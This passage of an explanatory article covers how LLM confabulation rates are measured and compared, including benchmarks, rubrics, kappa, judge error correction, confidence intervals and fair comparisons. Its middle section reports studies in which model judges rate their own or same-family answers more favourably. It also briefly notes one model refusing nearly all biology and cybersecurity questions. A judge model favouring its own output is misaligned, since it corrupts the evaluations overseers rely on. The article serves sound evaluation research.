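| Prompts resembling ChatGPT conversations | 1.1% | 7.3% (major errors) |
| HalluHard, law, no search | 46.9% | |
| HalluHard, medical guidelines, no search | 83.8% | |
| HalluHard, programming, no search | | 41.2% |

The HalluHard rates are far higher, as one would expect from hard questions, strict citation rules and no search. More surprisingly, between the two sets of OpenAI figures, the claim-level rate fell by three quarters while the response-level rate rose by half. A simple improvement in the model should have lowered both, so the prompts, grading or settings must have changed as well. Rates from different OpenAI documents therefore can't show a trend over time.

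Comparisons within one document are safer, but they still depend on the baseline and on whether errors are counted by claim or by response. Aigazine describes the improvement in GPT-5.2 as a drop of roughly 30% to 40%. The drop was 47% by claim and 34% by response compared with GPT-5.1, but 27% by claim and 21% by response compared with GPT-5. GPT-5.1 had done slightly worse than GPT-5 on both measures, so the improvement looks larger when GPT-5.1 is the baseline.

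### Harder prompts in the 2026 system cards

In 2026, OpenAI reported results on prompts that it had chosen to be difficult. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026), from May, uses three sets:

- prompts representative of ChatGPT conversations that involve a lot of factual claims;
- conversations in which users of earlier models had flagged a factual error;
- difficult medical, legal and financial prompts.

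A model judge with web access checks the responses for factual errors, and OpenAI calculates the share of claims with an error and the share of responses with at least one.

The first set is the closest to everyday use, but it leaves out conversations in which facts matter less. OpenAI warns that results on these prompts don't show how common errors are in production, so the relative changes between models are more informative than the rates. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 — August Updates* (2026) uses the same three sets to compare two new models with GPT-5.5 Instant. GPT-5.6 Sol's factual error rates were roughly 60% lower on all three sets. The smaller GPT-5.6 Luna's were more than 60% lower on the medical, legal and financial prompts and roughly 30% lower on the other two sets. OpenAI says the judge had web access but doesn't say whether the tested models did.

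For the next major release, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) evaluates factual accuracy only on conversations that users had flagged. One measure is whether the model makes any error, and another is whether it repeats the error the user reported. GPT-6 Astra made substantially fewer errors than GPT-5.6 Sol and was significantly less likely to repeat the reported ones. The improvement was largest at the fastest settings, where the model does little reasoning.

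Flagged conversations are a good source of realistic mistakes, but they include only the mistakes somebody noticed. The second measure also needs a baseline, because many errors are arbitrary, and the model that made the original error might well avoid it by chance if it answered again. A new model should count as an improvement only if it repeats the error less often than the old one does on a second attempt.

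OpenAI has a method that could estimate the everyday rate of confabulation for a new model. In a pilot for its *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026), OpenAI took conversations broadly representative of recent traffic and removed identifying details. GPT-5.4 Thinking then wrote a new final reply to each, and an automated system labelled the results. OpenAI estimated that 99.9534% of the model's outputs would comply with its harassment policy, so about one in 2,100 would violate it.

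The pilot covered disallowed content and deceptive behaviour, but not ordinary factual errors. Factual errors would be harder to cover, because a judge can often recognise harassment from the text alone but has to look up a date or a dosage. OpenAI also cautions that people's use of ChatGPT changes over time, and that it can't perfectly reconstruct the conditions of the original conversations. Imperfect reconstruction could be a serious problem for measuring factual accuracy if the original reply relied on a web page that has since changed.

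## Grading the answers and stating the uncertainty

Any measured confabulation rate includes grading errors. Few teams have the resources to grade thousands of answers by hand, so teams usually write grading rules, called a rubric, have people label a sample, and test a model judge against those labels. If the judge does well enough, it grades the rest.

### Writing the rubric

The rubric has to define what counts as an error, and vague wording can ruin the results. In *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks*, Valjakka, Mylläri and colleagues (2026) collected 900 answers from three small models to questions that came with short reference answers. A person labelled each answer for factual correctness. Seven model judges then graded the same answers under two main rubrics. They checked, in effect, whether the reference backed up everything in the answer under the "support"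 rubric, and whether the answer contained anything false under the "accuracy" rubric.

As with summaries, the two tests disagree when an answer adds a true detail that isn't in the reference. Under the support rubric, GPT-5.4 flagged 110 of the 166 Llama 3 8B answers that the person had judged sound, compared with 20 under the accuracy rubric. Using a more capable judge doesn't reliably solve this. GPT-5.4 did worse under the support rubric than the smaller GPT-5-mini, while Claude Opus 4.7 did fairly well under both rubrics. A longer version of the accuracy rubric didn't consistently improve the results.

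A rubric also needs a rule for hedged answers. *Halluscoring 2026* (2026) counts a confident invention as a hallucination, but counts a wrong answer that admits uncertainty as only an error.

### How far people agree

Before testing a judge, at least two people should label the same answers independently. Suppose they grade 100 answers as follows.

| | Second grader: confabulation | Second grader: sound | Total |
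|---|---|---|---|
| First grader: confabulation | 20 | 5 | 25 |
| First grader: sound | 10 | 65 | 75 |
| Total | 30 | 70 | 100 |

They agree on 85 answers, but some of that agreement would happen by luck. If they had handed out the same numbers of labels at random, they would both have chosen "confabulation" for 7.5 answers on average (25% × 30% of 100) and "sound" for 52.5, making 60 in all. Cohen's kappa is the share of the remaining room for agreement that they achieved:

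kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement) = (0.85 − 0.60) / (1 − 0.60) ≈ 0.63.

Correcting for chance agreement matters most when confabulations are rare. If one grader flags three answers out of 100, another flags four, and only one answer is on both lists, the graders agree on 95% of the answers, but kappa is 0.26. It is low because they mostly disagree about which answers are bad. *Statistically Significant Results On Biases and Errors of LLMs* (2025) found this pattern among three model judges in a category where nearly every label was "False". It gives 0.60 as a common minimum for kappa and notes that many texts recommend 0.80.

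How well people agree depends heavily on the material. Valjakka's two annotators reached 0.81 on 300 answers. The annotators for *Halluscoring 2026*, who had verified answers and supporting evidence, reached 0.94 to 0.98. In *Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection* (2026), which chose answers that shared few words with human-written ones, agreement on document-grounded answers was 0.46 by Fleiss' kappa, a version of kappa for more than two graders. When people agree this poorly, comparing a judge with any one of them isn't very informative, and it's probably better to fix the rubric first.

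### Testing a model judge

A judge lowers the measured rate when it misses confabulations and raises it when it flags sound answers. Sensitivity is the share of real confabulations the judge flags, and specificity is the share of sound answers it passes. The table shows both for GPT-5.4 under the accuracy rubric, calculated from the error counts that Valjakka and colleagues published.

| Model that wrote the answers | Sensitivity | Specificity | Kappa with the human labels |
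|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 121 of 134 (90%) | 146 of 166 (88%) | 0.78 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 97 of 114 (85%) | 170 of 186 (91%) | 0.77 |
| Mistral 7B | 136 of 153 (89%) | 107 of 147 (73%) | 0.62 |

Under the support rubric, kappa was between 0.02 and 0.31 for the same judge and the same answers.

Many validation samples are small. Fan and colleagues had two postgraduates check about 120 claims from ten HalluHard responses, which took around ten hours. Their judge agreed with the human consensus 97% of the time on whether the cited work existed, but only 88% of the time on whether it supported the claim. The two postgraduates agreed with each other 93% of the time on support. The judge was therefore weaker on support, and unsupported content accounts for most of the confabulations in that benchmark. These percentages, like the 95% for MirageBench's judge, aren't corrected for chance agreement.

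### One man's life as the answer key

Public sources can be wrong or incomplete, so even careful graders may miss an invented claim. In *MonperrusBench* (2026), the software researcher Martin Monperrus avoided this problem by asking each model for a "biography of Martin Monperrus" and checking the replies against what he knew of his own life. His text mentions 29 models, although the full results list 33. Of the 33, 13 made no factual errors, and the other 20 made between one and at least ten. GPT-4 got his birth year wrong, and Grok 4 credited him with invented awards and with an interest in photography that an outside grader could hardly have ruled out.

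The benchmark can show that a model confabulates about a real person with a modest public profile, but not how often, because each model wrote only one answer about one man. One error-free biography is statistically compatible with a model that makes mistakes in up to 95% of biographies, so Monperrus goes too far in concluding that some models have achieved zero hallucination. The counts also depend on how much each model wrote, and the longest reply was eight times as long as the shortest. Qwen3-235B wrote only that no widely recognised person had that name, which is closer to an abstention than to a good biography. Monperrus also has publications and open-source software, so models were probably trained on more information about him than about most private individuals. Asking several hundred people to check their own biographies would be a much better test.

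Monperrus also tried to automate the checking. He gave five model judges a list of the false statements he had found across all the biographies, and asked which of them appeared in each text. Gemini 3 Pro did best, with an F1 score of 0.93. F1 combines precision, the share of flagged statements that were real errors (99%), with recall, the share of real errors that the judge found (87.5%):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

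The other four judges scored between 0.29 and 0.81. This task is much easier than detecting confabulations, because the judge only has to match a text against a list. The judge would miss any invention that Monperrus hadn't already caught.

### Finding planted errors in science answers

Models do much worse without such a list. For *ReFACT*, Wang, Preiß and colleagues (2026) took popular answers from Reddit's r/AskScience forum and had a model plant an error in each by negating a sentence or replacing a technical term. In one answer about cell replication, "your DNA" became "your RNA". Human annotators threw out the implausible results, which left 1,001 altered answers. Nine models then had to detect, locate and correct the errors, given only the question and answer.

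GPT-4o told altered answers from originals 67% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. It located 66% of the negated sentences but only 47% of the replaced terms. Even when the researchers marked the wrong term, it supplied the right one in only 28% of cases. Of the 5,826 wrong locations the researchers analysed, 61% had nothing to do with the actual error. Models often picked a prominent scientific term instead.

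Showing the models the original and altered answers side by side didn't generally help. GPT-4o's accuracy fell to 60% and its F1 score from 0.67 to 0.53, though Gemma 3 12B's accuracy rose from 65% to 71%.

Wang and colleagues conclude that model judges are unreliable for scientific facts. That seems right for these judges working from memory, but all nine models are now old. A good grading system instead supplies a reference answer or lets the judge search. The errors were artificial changes to human writing, so they may be easier or harder to spot than a model's own confabulations. Some of the labels are also debatable, since pairs of annotators agreed only 73% of the time on a sample of 100.

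### Judges that favour their own family

Judges can also be biased towards particular models. Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, had eight current models answer 620 questions from practising doctors, then had each model rank all eight answers without seeing who wrote them. On average, a judge ranked its own answer 1.22 places higher than the other judges ranked it. The effect ranged from 0.32 places for Qwen3.8-27B to 2.94 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Judges ranked answers from their own model family 1.27 places higher, though this figure includes their own answers.

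*Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) isolated the family effect by never letting a judge grade its own answers. Across four older open-weight families, a judge gave models from its own family 6.7 percentage points more support than judges from other families did (95% interval 5.3 to 8.4 points). Comparing judges on the same family's answers matters because a simpler method, which compares how one judge treats different families, made the strongest family look very biased and the weakest almost unbiased.

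Both studies measured preferences between answers, so their figures don't translate directly into confabulation rates. Two other studies are more relevant. Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, used yes-or-no requirements that a program could verify. When an answer failed a requirement, some judges were over 50% more likely to wrongly pass it if they had written it. A majority vote among judges from five model families reduced this bias but didn't remove it. In *The FACTS Grounding Leaderboard* (2025), which tests whether answers stick to a supplied document, models rated their own answers 3.23% higher on average.

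Not all judge models favour their own answers or those of models in the same family. *Play Favorites* (2025) found family bias in GPT and Claude judges but not in Llama or Mistral ones. *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (2026) found no family bias in three model families after adjusting for answer quality. In *Eliciting Intrinsic Hallucinations in LLMs via Semantically Equivalent Adversarial Attacks* (2026), a Gemini judge showed no sign of favouring its own answers when checked against human labels for hallucination.

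The direction of a possible bias still matters when interpreting a result. HalluHard's judge runs on GPT-5-mini, so family bias would have favored GPT-5.2. That bias can't explain why Claude Opus 4.5 did better than GPT-5.2 with web search, but it might have contributed to GPT-5.2's lead without web search.

### Correcting the rate for the judge's mistakes

If researchers know a judge's sensitivity and specificity, they can estimate the true rate from the measured one. The judge flags a share of the real confabulations equal to its sensitivity, plus a share of the sound answers equal to one minus its specificity:

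measured rate = sensitivity × true rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true rate).

Solving for the true rate gives

true rate = (measured rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1).

Rogan and Gladen published this formula in 1978, and *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) recommends it for model judges. Suppose a judge with sensitivity 0.85 and specificity 0.95 flags 10% of answers. The estimated true rate is (0.10 + 0.95 − 1) / (0.85 + 0.95 − 1) = 0.05 / 0.80, or 6.25%. Out of 1,000 answers, the judge would correctly flag about 53 of the 62 or 63 real confabulations and wrongly flag about 47 sound answers, so nearly half of its flags would be false alarms.

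With these error rates, the same judge overstates true rates below 25% and understates those above. Uncorrected grading therefore tends to make good and bad models look more alike than they are.

The accuracy of the correction depends on the hand labels used to estimate the judge's sensitivity and specificity. If each estimate came from 100 labelled answers, and the judge then graded 1,000 new ones, the 95% interval around the 6.25% would be roughly 1% to 12%. With perfectly known error rates, it would be about 4% to 9%. Most of the extra uncertainty comes from the specificity, so when confabulations are uncommon, it makes sense to label more sound answers than confabulated ones. Lee and colleagues give a procedure for choosing the split.

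It can also be a mistake to apply a judge's error rates on one model's answers to another model's answers. GPT-5.4 flagged 58.7% of the Mistral answers in Valjakka's data, while the person flagged 51%. Correcting the 58.7% with GPT-5.4's error rates on the Llama answers gives 59.6%, slightly further from the person's figure. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) reports a case in which sharing error rates between models made the better model look worse, with high confidence. Fiedler recommends checking sensitivity + specificity − 1, the denominator of the correction formula, separately for each model. If it is near zero, the judge is barely better than chance and the correction becomes unstable.

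### When the failure is rare

Small grading errors matter much more when the behaviour being measured is rare. Suppose a judge flags 30 of 10,000 answers, or 0.3%. If it wrongly flags 0.1% of sound answers, about ten of those 30 flags are false alarms. Researchers would need to hand-check roughly 3,000 sound answers and find no false alarms to be 95% confident that the false-positive rate was at most 0.1%. Few validation samples come close to that size, which makes it hard to confirm the very low rates that developers report for some misbehaviours in production traffic.

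*When Evaluators Cry Wolf* (2026) describes this problem at MagicSchool, an educational AI company, where false positives could outnumber real failures even at a false-positive rate of 1%. Missed failures can be just as misleading. In *Catching One in Five* (2026), a judge caught only about a fifth of the failure patterns in AI agents that handle transactions, and in one dataset it reported no failures, so no formula could recover the true rate from its results.

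### Confidence intervals

Even perfect grading leaves the uncertainty that comes from testing a limited number of questions. If 30 of 600 answers contain confabulations, the rate is 5%, but another 600 questions of the same kind would probably give a slightly different figure. The standard error measures this variation. For a rate r among n independent answers, it is

√(r(1 − r)/n),

which is about 0.9 percentage points here. Adding and subtracting 1.96 standard errors gives an approximate 95% interval of 3.3% to 6.7%. The Wilson method, which works better for low rates, gives about 3.5% to 7%. If researchers repeated the whole test many times, about 95% of such intervals would contain the true rate for that kind of question. Halving the width takes about four times as many questions.

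The calculation assumes that the answers are independent. Answers to questions about the same topic or document often aren't, because a model that misunderstands a passage may get every question about it wrong. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, examined DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages. Allowing for the shared passages made the standard error about three times larger, so the test was about as precise as one with 1,000 independent questions.

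Asking the same question repeatedly has a similar problem. Asking 60 questions ten times each produces 600 answers but still samples only 60 questions. The repeats average out the randomness in the model's replies, but they don't reduce the chance that the 60 questions were unusually hard. The usual remedy is to average the repeats for each question, or to calculate the interval by resampling whole questions or topics instead of single answers. Researchers often don't do this enough. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding by Messing that standard errors in typical evaluation pipelines are 40% to 60% too small.

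### Comparing two models question by question

When two models answer the same questions, comparing only their overall rates ignores how they did on each question. Suppose model A confabulates on 30 of 600 questions and model B on 45, a difference of 2.5 percentage points. If we treat the two sets of answers as unrelated, the 95% interval for the difference runs from −0.2 to 5.2 points, so the models might confabulate equally often.

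Now suppose that both models confabulated on 25 of the questions, only A on five, and only B on 20. The 25 shared failures don't distinguish the models, so the comparison depends on the other 25. Comparing the models question by question gives an interval of 0.9 to 4.1 points for the same 2.5-point difference, which is good evidence that B confabulates more on questions of this kind.

*Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) uses a programming test with 164 questions as an example. Comparing two typical models by their overall scores can reliably detect only differences of about 11 points or more. Comparing them question by question lowers this threshold to 8 points, and also averaging over repeated answers lowers it to between 2 and 4.

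Leaderboards need one more precaution because they allow many comparisons at once. Twenty models make 190 pairs, and even if all the models were equally good, nine or ten pairs would on average differ "significantly" at the usual 5% level. *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing models, adjusts its results for the total number of comparisons, including those a researcher might not have planned to report.

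## Comparing models fairly

Two benchmarks can rank the same pair of models in opposite orders. Artificial Analysis' *GLM-5.2 is the new leading open weights model* (2026) gives Z.ai's GLM-5.2 a hallucination rate of 28.1% on AA-Omniscience. Claude Fable 5's rate was 48% according to arrowtsx.dev and 55% according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 costs twice as much*. But GLM-5.2 does worse on the HalluHard leaderboard, averaging 74.8% against 59.7% for Fable 5.

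### Why the order reverses

The different denominators alone could explain the reversal. AA-Omniscience excludes correct answers from its denominator, while HalluHard includes correct claims. The closest AA-Omniscience equivalent of HalluHard's rate is the share of attempted answers that are wrong, which we can calculate from the published figures.

GLM-5.2 answered 25.1% of the questions correctly. Its wrong answers were 28.1% of the other 74.9%, or about 21% of all questions. For Fable 5, Artificial Analysis (2026) reported an index score of 40 at launch, which is its accuracy minus its share of wrong answers, in percentage points. Combining this with the 55% hallucination rate gives

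accuracy = (0.40 + 0.55) / (1 + 0.55) ≈ 61%.

In the table below, asterisks mark calculated figures.

| Measure | GLM-5.2 | Claude Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers, share of all questions | 25% | about 61%* |
| Wrong answers, share of all questions | about 21%* | about 21%* |
| Wrong answers, share of responses that weren't correct | 28% | 55% |
| Wrong answers, share of attempted answers | about 46%* | about 26%* |
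| HalluHard average | 74.8% | 59.7% |

The two models gave wrong answers to about the same share of questions. Fable 5 has the higher hallucination rate because that rate divides wrong answers by the number of questions the model didn't answer correctly, and Fable 5 had far fewer of those. As a share of attempted answers, GLM-5.2's errors are much more common, and the two models rank in the same order on HalluHard.

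The models' willingness to abstain is part of the same explanation. GLM-5.2 attempted only 47% of the AA-Omniscience questions, while Fable 5 attempted at least 82%. Abstaining directly lowers the hallucination rate on AA-Omniscience. On HalluHard, it only removes some claims from the sample, and models abstain less in long answers. Knowing how often each model abstained on HalluHard would help.

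The gap between models probably also depends on the type of question. Fan and colleagues published results by subject for two older models from the same companies, GLM-4.7 and Claude Opus 4.5, both without search. GLM-4.7's rate was higher than Claude Opus 4.5's by 34 percentage points on programming and 23 on law, but by only 7 on research papers and 5 on medical guidelines. If the same pattern holds for their successors, the size of the gap on HalluHard depends heavily on the benchmark's mix of subjects.

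Answer length is harder to separate from the other explanations. In the three subjects with citations, HalluHard checks at most five claims per response, so a long answer doesn't count for more than a short one. In programming, one invention fails the whole response, so longer code is more likely to fail, and the older models differed most in programming. But GLM-4.7 also did worse in the other three subjects, by an average of 12 points, so the length of its code can't explain the whole gap.

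GLM-5.2 presumably ran HalluHard without search, because Fan and colleagues tested no open-weight model with search, so comparing it with Fable 5 is fair only if Fable 5 also ran without search. Fable 5's AA-Omniscience score includes some answers from Claude Opus 4.8, because Anthropic's safety filters passed 9% of the questions to that model and Artificial Analysis counted its answers as Fable 5's. This can't account for the difference in hallucination rates. Even if Opus 4.8 had answered all of those questions wrong, Fable 5's own rate would still have been about 41%.

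### Three rates for one model

By September, Fable 5 had three published rates on AA-Omniscience: 55% at launch, 48% as quoted by arrowtsx.dev nine days later, and 63.6% from Artificial Analysis (2026). The 48% may come from a lower reasoning setting, since Artificial Analysis often lists a model several times at different settings, but the blog post doesn't specify one.

The rise in Fable 5's hallucination rate from 55% to 63.6% probably has more to do with grading than with the model. In August, Artificial Analysis (2026) replaced the benchmark's model judge, Gemini 3 Flash Preview, with GPT-5.6 Luna and updated all its published scores. It described the effect as small because most models' scores on its overall Intelligence Index changed by less than a point, but a hallucination rate can change much more. Fable 5's accuracy rose from about 61% to 65.4%, perhaps because the new judge accepted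 more near misses, while its wrong answers stayed at 21–22% of all questions. Most of the increase therefore came from a smaller denominator, which is the number of questions the model did not answer correctly.

A fair comparison uses rates from the same judge and the same version of the questions. The 28.1% and 55% in the table both date from June, before the judge changed. Comparing GLM-5.2's June rate with Fable 5's September rate would have exaggerated the gap by almost nine points.

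### Search, prompts and language

Search can change how models rank, as it did for GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5 on HalluHard. It can also make a test so easy that it no longer separates models. Fan and colleagues report that GPT-5 with reasoning and search gets 95.1% of SimpleQA questions right, nearly twice GPT-5's closed-book score. About 3% of SimpleQA's reference answers may be wrong, so a better model could score only slightly higher.

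Instructions can matter as much as search. GPT-5-mini's wrong answers nearly quadrupled when Kalai and colleagues told it to guess. A chatbot's system prompt, the standing instructions that its developer puts before every conversation, could presumably shift its behaviour in the same way. In its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, Artificial Analysis commits to testing all models under identical conditions, including consistent prompts. That makes the comparison fair, but it doesn't show how often each model would abstain under the system prompt its users get.

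Language is another condition to report. Artificial Analysis runs its main suite, including AA-Omniscience, in English. It tests 16 languages separately, but with multiple-choice questions, which measure accuracy and not whether a model admits ignorance. *Beware AI's Tall Tales* (Jiang, Lu and colleagues) evaluated hallucination in Chinese. Comparing its ranking with an English one wouldn't isolate the effect of language, because the questions and grading also differ. A cleaner test would translate one set of questions and give both versions to the same models.

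### Reasoning effort and length

Developers let users choose how much a model reasons before it answers. Fan and colleagues varied this setting on HalluHard's legal questions and measured the share of claims that were hallucinated.

| Reasoning effort | GPT-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 46.4% | not tested |
| Low | 28.8% | 46.2% |
| Medium | 33.5% | 44.7% |
| High | 25.7% | 44.8% |

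With no reasoning, GPT-5.2 had about the same rate as Opus 4.5 at low effort. With both at high effort, GPT-5.2 was 19 points better. A ranking that used one setting per model could therefore show a tie or a wide gap, depending on the settings. GPT-5.2 also did worse at medium effort than at low, though this may be chance because the claims come from only 100 questions.

Default effort settings differ between models, so testing every model at its default doesn't make the comparison fair. The rates in HalluHard's main results match those for GPT-5.2 at medium effort and Opus 4.5 at high effort. The names of the settings also aren't comparable between companies. Across the Intelligence Index, GPT-5.6 Sol used 12 million tokens at medium effort, slightly fewer than the 13.1 million that Claude Fable 5.1 used at low. At its highest setting, Fable 5.1 used 143.7 million. Matching models by number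 of tokens or cost per question would be better than matching them by setting name.

Raising a model's effort setting may make little difference near the top of the range. Artificial Analysis reports that Claude Fable 5.2's accuracy on the current version of AA-Omniscience is 77% at its third-highest effort setting and 79% at its highest. The model answers 12% or 13% of all questions incorrectly at both settings.

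Small differences in hallucination rate are even less informative for a model this accurate. Fable 5.2 fails to correctly answer only about 630 of the current version's 3,000 questions, so its hallucination rate of about 57% has a 95% interval of roughly plus or minus four points, not counting grading errors.

More reasoning also tends to produce longer answers with more claims. As Opus 4.5's effort rose from low to high, the number of claims available for checking rose from 1,184 to 1,454. Its hallucination rate hardly changed, so the number of hallucinated claims rose by about a fifth, from roughly 547 to 651. The longer answers contained more correct information but also more errors. GPT-5.2's answers grew too, but its hallucination rate fell so much that it made about a third fewer hallucinated claims at high effort than with no reasoning. A ranking should therefore give the number of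 claims per answer alongside the claim-level rate.

### Versions with the same name

A model's name may not identify which version researchers tested. In August 2026, OpenAI put a new version of GPT-5.6 Sol into ChatGPT but kept the July version in Codex, its coding product. Two researchers testing "GPT-5.6 Sol" then could have found different but correct confabulation rates. OpenAI distinguishes the versions by month, and anyone reporting a rate should do the same.

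Small updates can change how readily a model guesses. Between Claude Fable 5 and Fable 5.1, accuracy on AA-Omniscience rose from 65.4% to 67.2%, and the hallucination rate rose from 63.6% to 72.6%. As shares of all questions, correct and wrong answers each increased by about 1.8 points, so the index score stayed level. Whether this is an improvement depends on how much harm a wrong answer does.

### Which questions get into the test

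A benchmark can also be unfair because of how its makers chose the questions. They often try out candidate questions on existing models and keep the ones those models get wrong. This makes the test harder, but it also lowers those models' scores relative to other models.

Suppose models A and B each get 200 of 1,000 candidate questions wrong, and 40 of these errors are on the same questions. The researchers keep only the 360 questions that at least one of the two got wrong. A and B each had an error rate of 20% on the full set, but on this set their rate is 200/360, or 56%. A third model, C, is equally good but came out later and wasn't used to select the questions. If its errors were unrelated to those of A and B, it would get about 20% of the 360 questions wrong and appear much better than they are.

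In practice, models tend to get the same questions wrong, so C's rate would be somewhere between 20% and 56%. A and B would also avoid a few of their original errors on a second attempt, because some were due to chance. But the bias would still favour the newer model, which is a problem for anyone using old benchmarks to measure progress.

Lech Mazur's trap questions had each already led at least one model to confabulate, which inflates the rates for the models used to select them. The effect on the ranking depends on how many of the questions came from each model's failures. It is safer to choose questions without looking at any model's answers, or to select them with one group of models and rank a different group.

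### Answers in the training data

A comparison is biased in favor of a model that saw the test during training. The model can reproduce the reference answers, which lowers its measured confabulation rate without any improvement on other questions.

*Challenging Human-Level Models* reports that the best open models approached human-level scores on a well-known leaderboard run by Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. It attributes the high scores partly to improvements in the models and partly to test answers that had leaked into their training sets. When Hugging Face rebuilt the leaderboard with harder tests in 2024, some models rose or fell by as many as 59 places. Leakage can't explain all of that movement, since the new tests also measured somewhat different skills. The leaderboard covered general ability rather than confabulation specifically, but leaked trivia questions would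 cause the same problem in a confabulation test.

One defence against leaks is to keep most of the questions private and compare models' scores on the public and private ones. Artificial Analysis did this for 86 models at the launch of AA-Omniscience v1.1. On a scale from −100 to 100, the models scored an average of 0.2 points lower on the public questions than on the private ones. If the public questions had leaked widely, scores on them should have been higher. The correlation between public and private scores was 0.991, so the models ranked in nearly the same order on both.

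This is good evidence against widespread leakage, though an average over 86 models could hide leakage in one or two of them. It also can't detect leakage of the private questions, which Artificial Analysis has to send to a developer's servers to test any model that runs only there.

Training on a benchmark's questions is different from training on the facts they ask about. Fan and colleagues based HalluHard's research questions on papers published up to 2023, so that the papers would probably be in models' training data. If a model had a lower confabulation rate because it had learned the contents of those papers, the comparison would still be fair. HalluHard is also harder to memorise than a trivia set, because its answers are long and a language model writes new follow-up questions for each conversation.

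### Comparing at equal coverage

Two models may abstain at different rates even with ideal questions and identical conditions. A model that answers only when it is sure will usually get a smaller share of its answers wrong than one that attempts nearly every question. To check whether it is actually more reliable, we can compare the two at the same coverage (the share of questions answered).

This requires a measure of confidence for each answer. Researchers can ask the model to state its confidence, or repeat each question and see how often the answers agree. They start with the model's most confident answers and gradually include less confident ones. At each step they record the coverage and the share of included answers that are wrong. Plotting that share against coverage gives a curve for each model, and a lower curve means fewer errors at the same coverage.

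Suppose two models take a test of 1,000 questions. The cautious model answers 500 and gets 100 wrong, an error rate of 20%. The bold model answers 900 and gets 270 wrong, an error rate of 30%. These rates don't show which model is more reliable, because the models answered different numbers of questions. A fairer comparison would sort the bold model's answers by confidence and count the errors among its 500 most confident answers.

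| Bold model's answers, most confident first | Right | Wrong | Coverage so far | Errors so far, share of answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First 500 | 440 | 60 | 50% | 12% |
| Next 200 | 130 | 70 | 70% | 19% |
| Last 200 | 60 | 140 | 90% | 30% |

At 50% coverage, the bold model has an error rate of 12%, compared with 20% for the cautious one. The bold model could answer 200 more questions than the cautious model and still have a slightly lower error rate. Its developer could make it more reliable by having it abstain more often.

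The result depends on how well the confidence scores separate right answers from wrong ones. If the bold model were equally confident in both, discarding its least confident answers would remove right and wrong ones in proportion. Its error rate would stay at 30% at any coverage, and the cautious model would be better at 50% coverage. Uninformative scores also make the bold model worse for its users, because the scores don't show which answers to check.

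The cautious model's curve is harder to extend beyond 50%, because that means making the model answer questions it would otherwise decline. The additional answers may be very poor, as GPT-5-mini's were when Kalai and colleagues pushed it to guess, so it's usually better to compare the two models at the lower of their coverage levels.

We can compare GLM-5.2 and Fable 5 without confidence scores. Fable 5 answered far more of the AA-Omniscience questions, and 26% of its answers were wrong, compared with 46% of GLM-5.2's. If Fable 5 discarded answers at random until it reached GLM-5.2's coverage of 47%, its error rate would still be about 26%. GLM-5.2 could have a lower error rate at equal coverage only if Fable 5 were much more confident in its wrong answers than in its right ones, which seems unlikely.

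GLM-5.2 may still be better at abstaining when it doesn't have the answer, as its 28% appears to show. But the two models failed on different questions, and the ones Fable 5 failed may be questions that any model is more likely to guess at. A fairer test would compare them only on questions that neither answered correctly.

### Bare models or finished products

Researchers also disagree about whether to test the bare model or the product people normally use. A bare model answers from its training alone, under the tester's instructions, while a product may add search, a system prompt, safety filters and sometimes a second model.

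The main argument for testing bare models is that it gives researchers more control. If a product does well, the reason may be its search engine, and its results may change when web pages change. It is also difficult to treat models equally with search on. Fan and colleagues left out Gemini with search because their judge couldn't open the links it returned, and they left out open-weight models with search because the services that ran those models didn't offer it. A ranking of products would have excluded many of the models in their study. Bare tests are also useful to companies that build their own products on a model and supply their own documents and tools.

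The argument for testing products is that they are what people use. Search halved Claude Opus 4.5's average hallucination rate on HalluHard, so the figure without search would greatly overstate the problem for someone who always has search on. Someone choosing between two chatbots has little use for a ranking of configurations that neither company offers.

It isn't always clear which answers should count as a model's own. Fable 5's safety filters pass some questions to another model, Opus 4.8, so testers have to decide how to score those answers. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that Artificial Analysis counted them as Fable 5's, while Vals AI published two sets of scores, one that included Opus 4.8's answers and one that treated each refusal as a failure. Vals AI also found that Fable 5 refused nearly all questions about biology and cybersecurity.

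Publishing both scores is better, but neither is quite right for measuring confabulation. Tests of ability count a refusal as a failure, but a model that refuses to answer hasn't stated anything false. When calculating a confabulation rate, testers should count refusals as abstentions and report how many there were.

Product tests are more relevant to how common confabulation is, because prevalence concerns what people encounter. Bare tests are more useful for studying why a model confabulates and whether training has reduced it. A compromise is to give every model the same tools. Artificial Analysis does this in some of its tests of office work by running every model in Stirrup, its own open-source software. Doing the same with HalluHard would show how much of Opus 4.5's advantage with search came from the model and how much from Anthropic's search tool.

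Tests of finished work can also penalize confabulation without measuring its rate. In Artificial Analysis' version of Harvey's legal benchmark, models complete 120 private tasks, and a panel of three model judges checks the resulting documents against the source material. A document with a material hallucination gets no credit, even if it meets every other requirement, much as a law firm would judge it. But a low score could result from either confabulation or other flaws in the work, so it can't be used as a confabulation rate.

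### Reading a published ranking

Before relying on a ranking of models by confabulation, it is worth checking the following:

- what the rate is a share of, and whether the ranking also gives accuracy and the share of questions each model answered;
- whether the errors are counted by claim or by response, and how long the answers were;
- whether all the models had the same search tools, instructions and language, and a similar amount of reasoning;
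- which version of each model the testers used, and whether a second model supplied some of the answers;
- whether the same judge graded the same version of the questions for every model;
- how the questions were chosen, and which models the makers tried them on;
- whether the questions and answers were public before the models were trained;
- whether the gap between two models is larger than the uncertainty in their rates.

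## Whether confabulation outnumbers other failures

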